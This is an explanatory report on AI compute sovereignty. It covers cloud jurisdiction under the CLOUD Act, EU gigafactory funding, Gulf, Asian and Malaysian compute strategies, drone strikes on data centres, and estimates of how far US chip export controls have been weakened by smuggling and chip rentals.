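A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019. European data protection law limits companies' ability to hand over personal data solely because a foreign court demands it, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. In June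 2025 Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said it had never happened.

The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to decrypt data, so an order can be nearly useless if only the customer holds the keys. Encryption protects stored files well but is less effective for AI, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before processing it. Newer chips can shield data from the data centre's staff during processing, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

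Washington's power to switch off computing services comes from sanctions and export controls, not from the act, and it would remain even if the EU reached an agreement on data.

### Four kinds of control

Advertisements for "sovereign clouds" often don't distinguish between where a data centre is, who owns it, who runs it day to day and who supplies its chips. Four European examples show how these can differ.

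| Service | Location | Owner | Operator | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Amazon data centre in Frankfurt | Germany | American | American | Mostly American designs |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, opened in January 2026 | Germany | American | Amazon subsidiaries with staff living in the EU | Mostly American designs |
| Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software | France | Orange and Capgemini, both French | French | American designs |
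| The Jupiter supercomputer | Germany | European public bodies | A German research centre | Nvidia |

A data center's location determines which country's police can enter it and which country's grid powers it. Ownership matters most under the US CLOUD Act, because a US court can order Amazon to hand over data but cannot order Orange's French business to do so in the same way. The company that runs the machines day to day can read the data on them or shut them down. The chip supplier cannot do this to installed machines, but the owner depends on it for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

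Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers more protection against interference by staff in Seattle than against an order to Amazon itself. Bleu reduces that legal exposure but still depends on Microsoft for updates. Even Jupiter, which comes closest to public control, contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

### Europe's reliance on American clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest of them, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and the American companies took most of the growth.

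These shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary storage and office software, so they are only a rough guide to AI. A June 2026 European Commission report, quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), warned that this dependence will "continue to expose data to third-country access" and that it puts continuity of service at risk. It also found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

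The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes a shortage of data centres from dependence on foreign providers, and treats them as two stages of the same supply chain. Fixing the shortage can increase the dependence, because the fastest way to get more data centres is to let Amazon and Microsoft build them.

### Sovereignty as a condition of purchase

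Governments are large cloud customers, so they can set conditions when they buy. France has gone furthest. To qualify for its SecNumCloud label, which French authorities require for sensitive state data, a provider must be protected from non-European law. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Google therefore works in France through S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls.

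Early drafts of an EU cloud security certificate set similar conditions for its highest level, but a 2024 draft dropped them after the Netherlands, Ireland and other members objected that they would shut out good American services. The Commission then turned to its own purchasing, inviting bids in October 2025 for €180 million of cloud services and scoring bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty. The supply chain had the most weight, at 20%.

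On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to help triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. A public body would assess the risk of the work it wants done and choose a provider at the matching level.

Opinions about the likely effect differ sharply. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no American provider can meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, also expects a large effect. Its *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) calls the proposal discriminatory.

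In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it, because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. Its threshold, that a public service must contribute to "the preservation of public order", would leave out much of what public bodies do. According to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), researchers at Irion's institute also worry that the proposal pays too little attention to the environmental and social effects of so many new data centres.

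Both predictions could come true if the top levels exclude American companies but few contracts require them. The number of contracts at each level will therefore matter more than how strict the top level is. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal. In November members of the Parliament were pressing for less dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

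### Seven gigafactories

The EU supports 19 "AI factories", computing centres for researchers and small companies. In April 2025 the Commission announced five larger "gigafactories" to train and run the most advanced models. Each was to have at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, about four times as many as the largest AI factory, according to the Berlin think tank interface. When the Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, it had raised the number of sites to seven but lowered the minimum for four of them (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, lists the EU funding per site.

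| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of advanced AI chips per site | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in the first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site in the second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The EU would spend up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Member states must at least match this, which brings the public share to about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states have joined the scheme, but the Netherlands, where ASML is based, has not.

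Only the first €1 billion of EU money for AI gigafactories is certain. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which the member states have yet to agree on. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will promise to buy computing time, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, instead of paying for construction. Investors must raise the money first and will be paid for that computing time only once the machines run.

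This protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens, but it leaves the operator to find other customers for most of the capacity. European demand may not be enough, so the tender lets large American cloud companies be main customers in the early years. They may run their share of the site independently, and the services they sell from it need not meet the site's sovereignty conditions. Bidders who rely on a few such customers must submit a plan to attract more European ones over time. The Commission found that builders of new data centres in Europe often lease the space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster. A gigafactory with public support could end up doing the same.

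Investors have been slow to respond. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received no offers and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of offers means little by itself, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days before a deadline. The extension is a better sign that bidders were having trouble. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the original timetable was for the Commission to choose the winners in early 2027 and for the sites to start work within 18 months.

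### What €30 billion buys

Divided equally, the money comes to about €4.3 billion a site, or $4.9 billion at the exchange rate of July 2026. Servers with Nvidia's recent chips cost around $50,000 per chip:

$4.9 billion ÷ $50,000 ≈ 98,000 chips, if all the money goes on servers

$3.3 billion ÷ $50,000 ≈ 65,000 chips, if a third goes on buildings, power and other costs

The tender requires at least 600,000 chips across the seven sites, an average of about 86,000 each. That leaves $57,000 per chip, of which only $7,000 is for anything besides the server. To draw the full €5 billion of EU money at the 17% rate, the sites would also have to spend €29.4 billion on computing equipment, nearly the whole €30 billion. Either the sites will cost more in total, or they will draw less public money than the Commission has offered.

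Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. At that rate, it would spend as much as all seven gigafactories cost in about nine weeks. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but most of it is for AI and data centres, and the European money is spread over several years.

If the operators bought 600,000 of Nvidia's B200s, the seven sites would together have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee already had slightly more than that in November 2026. The operators will be able to buy faster chips by the time the sites open, but so will their American competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power, which is due as much to the EU's low starting point as to the size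 of the plan.

The gigafactories will use American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, more than the gigafactories' entire budget, and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones.

### Fifteen per cent by 2030

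On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed the much larger goal of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He had planned to report in March 2027 but published his first recommendations early because AI was advancing so fast. He estimated that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). So far the Commission has promised only to review the proposals.

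A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already published a strategy with the same target in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of scenarios for Europe in 2031, puts the continent's present share at about 5%, so Europe would have to triple its share of a total that is growing very quickly.

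Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will make chips equal to about 23 million H100s in 2026. Fifteen per cent of that is about 3.5 million, two and a half times the capacity of all seven gigafactories. Europe would need to install at least that much every year to hold a 15% share once it had one, even if Nvidia's output stopped growing. *Compute Forecast* also says that large data centres take years to build, so most capacity approved in 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031.

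If the target includes every chip on European soil, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could provide much of the increase, and Europe could reach 15% while controlling little more computing power than it does now. To reach 15% with European-owned chips alone, public and private investors would have to spend many times what they have planned for the gigafactories.

### The Gulf states: capital and energy for chips

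The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of state capital and cheap energy, which Europe's projects lack. They need American permission to import chips, and they have accepted American conditions to get it.

The first conditions concerned ties to China. G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The US and Emirati governments backed the deal with a security agreement.

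During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, enough to power about 3.75 million H100s. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE.

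The permits actually granted were smaller and came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The US government has since sought customers for complete packages of American AI through its export programme, and the Gulf states are obvious candidates.

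G42's fifth of the imports would be 100,000 chips a year, as many as a large European gigafactory must have in total. But American companies would run most of the campus, and the US government could stop shipments at any time. The UAE has given up much of its freedom to deal with China in exchange for far more computing capacity than it could have built with Chinese chips.

### Data centres under attack

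On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The drones caused structural damage and cut power to the equipment.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted storage, databases and computing. Banks, payment services and food delivery companies had outages, and Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data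 centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Iran had confirmed it meant to hit Amazon. The US military uses Amazon's cloud for several purposes, including running an Anthropic model for unclassified work, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its use of the cloud.

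Kahn (2026) concluded in Fortune that data centres have known, fixed locations that drones can hit. An enemy can disable a 5-gigawatt campus by destroying its transformers or cooling, without damaging the chips. Investors in the Gulf must now include air defence and insurance in their costs, which reduces the advantage of cheap energy.

The attack also weakens the usual argument for keeping data at home. A law that requires banks to store their records inside the country protects the records from foreign courts but stops banks from moving them out of range. Ukraine had such a restriction on government data and lifted it a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so officials could copy state registers to foreign clouds. Estonia addressed both risks in 2017 by agreeing with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important records in a data centre there, under Estonian control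 and with embassy-like protections.

### India, Japan and South Korea

India's government pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent AI chips from approved private companies. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion for five years. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips, at an average price to users of around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. Because the government owns none of the chips, it avoids the risk that they become outdated, but it can't be sure of having them in a crisis unless its contracts give it priority.

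At the same time, India is welcoming American cloud companies on a much larger scale. In late 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion. The February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. India will have a lot of compute on its territory, but foreign companies will own most of it.

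Japan has subsidised chip manufacturing as well as cloud computing. In December 2022 it classed cloud services as critical to economic security, and it has since subsidised Nvidia chips for domestic providers, including up to 50 billion yen in 2024 for one company, Sakura Internet. It has put far more into Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen (roughly $11 billion) to the company. Rapidus depends on technology from IBM and machines from ASML, and it still has to match TSMC's yields and win customers. If it succeeds, Japan will have a domestic factory for advanced AI processors, which no gigafactory would give Europe.

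South Korea has more bargaining power than either, because Nvidia needs memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Up to 50,000 were for government projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver.

The Korean government had to give up control over a national AI computing centre to get it built, an experience the European Commission might study. In mid-2025 it twice sought a partner for the centre and got no bids. Companies objected that the state would own 51% of the venture and could make them buy back its shares. The government cut its stake to below 30% and dropped the buyback, and a group led by Samsung SDS applied that October.

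### Malaysia between two suppliers

Malaysia has attracted both American and Chinese technology companies. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle have announced large investments there. Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent Nvidia chips in data centres in the southern state of Johor, near Singapore, and Huawei and Alibaba offer cloud services in the country.

The limits of this approach became clear in May 2025. A deputy minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Huawei's Ascend chips at national scale, starting with 3,000. She withdrew the remarks a day later, after they drew attention in Washington, and the trade ministry described the plan as a private project. The chips would have been a tiny part of Malaysia's capacity, but deploying them could have put its supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

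In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring companies to notify it at least 30 days before exporting or transhipping advanced American AI chips. The rule supported American efforts against smuggling and left Malaysian officials in charge of the permits. It didn't affect Chinese customers who rented the chips in Malaysia. The United States restricted such rentals in November 2026.

Malaysia's government can decide who gets land, water and electricity, but foreigners own most of the chips and use most of the output. Dealing with both sides has brought Malaysia investment, but has also made its largest new industry depend on two other governments' rules.

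### Does sovereign compute justify its price?

Critics object that governments are paying extra for capacity that still depends on foreign chips. They do pay more, but expensive electricity is a smaller part of the extra cost than European complaints suggest. In a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each chip uses about 16,400 kilowatt-hours a year. If an American operator pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a European one pays 15, the European pays about $1,500 more a year to run a chip that cost $50,000 with its server. Having too few customers would raise costs far more. A chip that is idle half the time costs twice as much per useful calculation as one that is always busy, and the large American clouds can keep their chips busier because they have customers around the world.

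Governments that buy foreign chips still depend on their suppliers, but a cut-off would hurt them more slowly than it would hurt governments that rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. A government that owns its chips can keep using them after a cut-off, although security updates and spare parts may stop. This gives it a few years to negotiate or find another supplier.

A government that wants this protection for tax records, hospitals and defence needs much less than a gigafactory. A trillion-parameter open model fits on two standard servers with 16 H100s in total, and a few thousand chips would let many officials use such a model at once. For this purpose it makes sense to insist on domestic ownership and operation, even at well above the market price.

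The case is much weaker if the aim is to compete with OpenAI or Google in training the best models. Seven sites that together cost what Amazon spends in nine weeks won't achieve that, even if they open on time. They could still help European researchers and smaller developers, who would otherwise have to rent from American companies, but that only justifies providing cheaper computing time, which India does without building anything.

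Governments can also gain security by controlling something that others need. Nvidia could not make its best chips without ASML's machines and South Korean memory, so the Dutch and South Korean governments have a way to respond if they are cut off. Building more data centres with Nvidia chips does not add this kind of leverage. Snabe's blueprint includes a larger European role in advanced semiconductors. This would take longer than a gigafactory to produce results, but it would address Europe's dependence on foreign chips, which the gigafactories would not reduce.

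## What the controls had achieved by autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the United States had been restricting AI chip exports for four years, and it had about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Officials, companies and researchers disagreed about how much of that gap the controls had caused, what they had cost American firms, and how many restricted chips had reached China anyway.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

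Chinese developers gained access to restricted American chips by buying smuggled ones or renting them in other countries. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, Nvidia saw the rentals as a way to preserve American leadership, while some officials saw them as a loophole.

In June 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. If the report is accurate, the engineers used the chips without bringing any into China.

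The main estimates of leakage count only smuggled chips, so they understate how much American hardware Chinese developers can use.

### Estimates built from known cases

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China in 2023. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS started from cases that six news outlets had reported, chose plausible ranges for the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders, and ran a simulation many times with different values.

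As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have been offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the 660,000 H100 equivalents cited earlier, estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips allegedly diverted from legal supply chains in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, and its central estimate is 700,000.

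The estimate based on alleged cases depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%:

282,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 350,000

282,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 2.8 million

These figures leave out the discount for false allegations, but they show why the final range is so wide. Epoch AI had little direct evidence on chips, so it based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

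Its results are close to earlier ones, shown here in H100 equivalents with 90% ranges.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS; 13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (the newsletter ChinaTalk; 176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the CNAS method. All three also rely on largely the same newspaper investigations.

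Investigators have documented far fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese universities and institutes paying roughly $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held about 450 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

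### What trade statistics can show

The highest prominent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about 1.1 million H100s, or 2 million H100 equivalents if the chips were all Blackwells, which do more work per watt. Epoch AI's range goes up to 1.6 million, but it stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis also had data for 2026.

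Part of the evidence is a mismatch in customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. But China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a company in Malaysia, which resells it to a buyer in China, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia.

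| Customs office | What it records |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | An export of $400,000 to Malaysia |
| China | An import of $400,000 from Taiwan |

Both entries are correct, but comparing them shows $400,000 of Taiwanese servers in China that Taiwan never sent there. The same gap would appear if the server contained only ordinary processors that anyone may export. The ratio of 75 is therefore evidence that nearly all the Taiwanese-made servers that reach China arrive through other places, but not that they contain restricted chips.

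Company accounts can mislead in a similar way. Nvidia booked 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but shipped less than 2% there, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Nvidia explained that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers, so they use price to identify AI servers. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. A standard AI server, with eight chips at around $50,000 each, costs about $400,000. This is much better evidence than the gap, although an average can't establish which chips the servers contain. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, a route that licensed H200s had to take in 2026.

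They put the value visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026:

$11 billion ÷ $50,000 ≈ 220,000 chips

220,000 × 1,875 watts per Blackwell chip ≈ 0.4 gigawatts

The other 1.1 gigawatts must reflect earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private sources. The firm sells the detailed data to subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't easily check the total.

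### The Megaspeed case

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list. One concerns employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers that include Alibaba. These rentals were legal as long as the chips stayed in those countries. Bloomberg found from customs data that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counted the other 50,000 as possible smuggling, but they could also have been in storage or in transit.

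The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

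*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less flattering account in the New York Times. The newspaper relied mainly on unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department replied that it had acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

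On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A criminal court applies a much higher standard. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

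On 8 December, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, with conspiring with two men already facing charges in the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the three diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, and that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges. One of the three men is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives.

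The new indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI's estimates count some chips twice. Epoch AI added the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together because they appeared to involve different buyers, but some of the Supermicro servers may have been for Megaspeed.

### How Jensen Huang's account changed

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and pointed out that one of Nvidia's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel later told lawmakers that American authorities had asked in late 2024 for records related to Megaspeed. The request makes Huang's confidence harder to explain, though it is not evidence of smuggling and doesn't prove that he knew of the inquiry.

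Huang resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, and Congress questioned him in the first week of December.

On 1 December, Huang told two House committees in a written statement that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". For much of the closed session, he answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

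Two days later, Huang made a narrower claim to the Senate Banking Committee: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict this claim. At the hearing, Huang told the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

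Huang had strong commercial reasons to deny that smuggling takes place, so his admission is good evidence that it does. He gave no figure, so we can't tell from his testimony whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million.

### The effect on the compute gap

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much smuggling has narrowed the gap. The calculation holds the American share of the world's AI compute at 72%, treats 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents as a third of China's total, and varies only the number of smuggled chips.

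| Smuggled H100 equivalents | China's share | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 11 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 8% | 9 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 15% | 5 to 1 |

Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls considerably without bringing China close to the United States. The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting them would further narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers.

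The controls account for only part of the gap, because American companies also spend far more. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, while Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. Tencent said in November 2025 that its investment for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. By then Chinese officials were also discouraging purchases from Nvidia, so American policy was only part of the reason for Tencent's shortfall.

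### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in capability than one might expect from the difference in computing power. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined many test results into one score, then measured how long Chinese developers took to match American scores. The method covers only released models, and developers can train models to do well on familiar tests.

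A short lag is compatible with a large shortage of chips, because AI improves so quickly. Suppose that the effective computing power behind the best models, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A developer who knows the same methods but has fewer chips then reaches each level later:

lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

With a gap of 7:1, the lag is ln 7 ÷ ln 10 years, or about ten months, and with a gap of 3:1 it is just under six months. If the controls had widened the gap from 3:1 to 7:1, they would have delayed Chinese models by about four months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that even effective controls may delay Chinese models by months rather than years. That delay may still be valuable to a government that expects AI to change warfare or speed up AI research itself.

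Followers also have ways to catch up that need fewer chips. They can read published research, or train a model on a better model's answers, which engineers call distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this.

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. The count includes only models whose hardware is known, and many of the foreign chips were legal when the developers bought them. Still, the count suggests that Chinese developers could not easily replace Nvidia.

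### Investment in Chinese chips

Critics of the controls point to the money now going into Chinese chips. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second, so state investment was already growing fast before October 2022 and grew somewhat faster afterwards. Three rounds are too few to measure a change in the trend, and the second came after the ZTE ban and the first restrictions on Huawei.

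Private spending on Chinese chipmakers rose more abruptly. The chip designer Cambricon reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Moore Threads, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 2023, raised about 8 billion yuan in a Shanghai share offering in December 2025, and its shares ended their first day at more than five times the offer price. Investors evidently expected Chinese chipmakers to profit from Nvidia's absence, though share prices and revenues also rose sharply at AI chip companies elsewhere.

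More investment has not yet produced comparable output. Huawei's production for 2026, measured in computing power, is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

### Why nobody can observe the world without controls

Measuring what the controls achieved requires knowing how many chips China would have had, and how good its models would have been, if the United States had never restricted exports. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't answer this. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and worldwide demand for AI chips jumped. China's government was also changing its policy, partly in response to the controls and partly for other reasons.

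Comparing China with another region doesn't work well either. Western European companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, yet all of Europe has only about 5% of the world's computing capacity. Access to chips is not enough to build a large AI industry, but it's impossible to tell from Europe what China would have done with the same access.

The controls also kept changing, so a study of "the controls" covers several policies of very different strength. Their effects are slow to appear, and some of the hardware China bought legally in 2023 was still useful in 2026.

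Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about what would have happened under different export rules, which is one reason Khan and colleagues' forecast for H200 sales covered such a wide range. DeepSeek's efficient models illustrate the same difficulty. A shortage of chips may have forced its engineers to find methods that need less computing power, as critics of the controls believe, but developers with plenty of chips also look for such methods, and DeepSeek might have built something better with more hardware.

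### The case that controls build a rival

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that the controls cost American companies sales and help Chinese competitors. He called them "a failure" in May 2025. As late as 1 December 2026 he warned the House that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, but he left that argument out of his Senate statement two days later. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar case in 2022. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that it led the lobbying in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The US government gained an interest too when it took a share of the revenue from H20 and H200 sales.

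The controls have cost Nvidia sales, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, less than half of what Nvidia's data centre business earned in the quarter to October 2026. Because memory and packaging were scarce, Nvidia could find other buyers for most of the chips that China did not get. The controls would cost it much more if supply caught up with demand.

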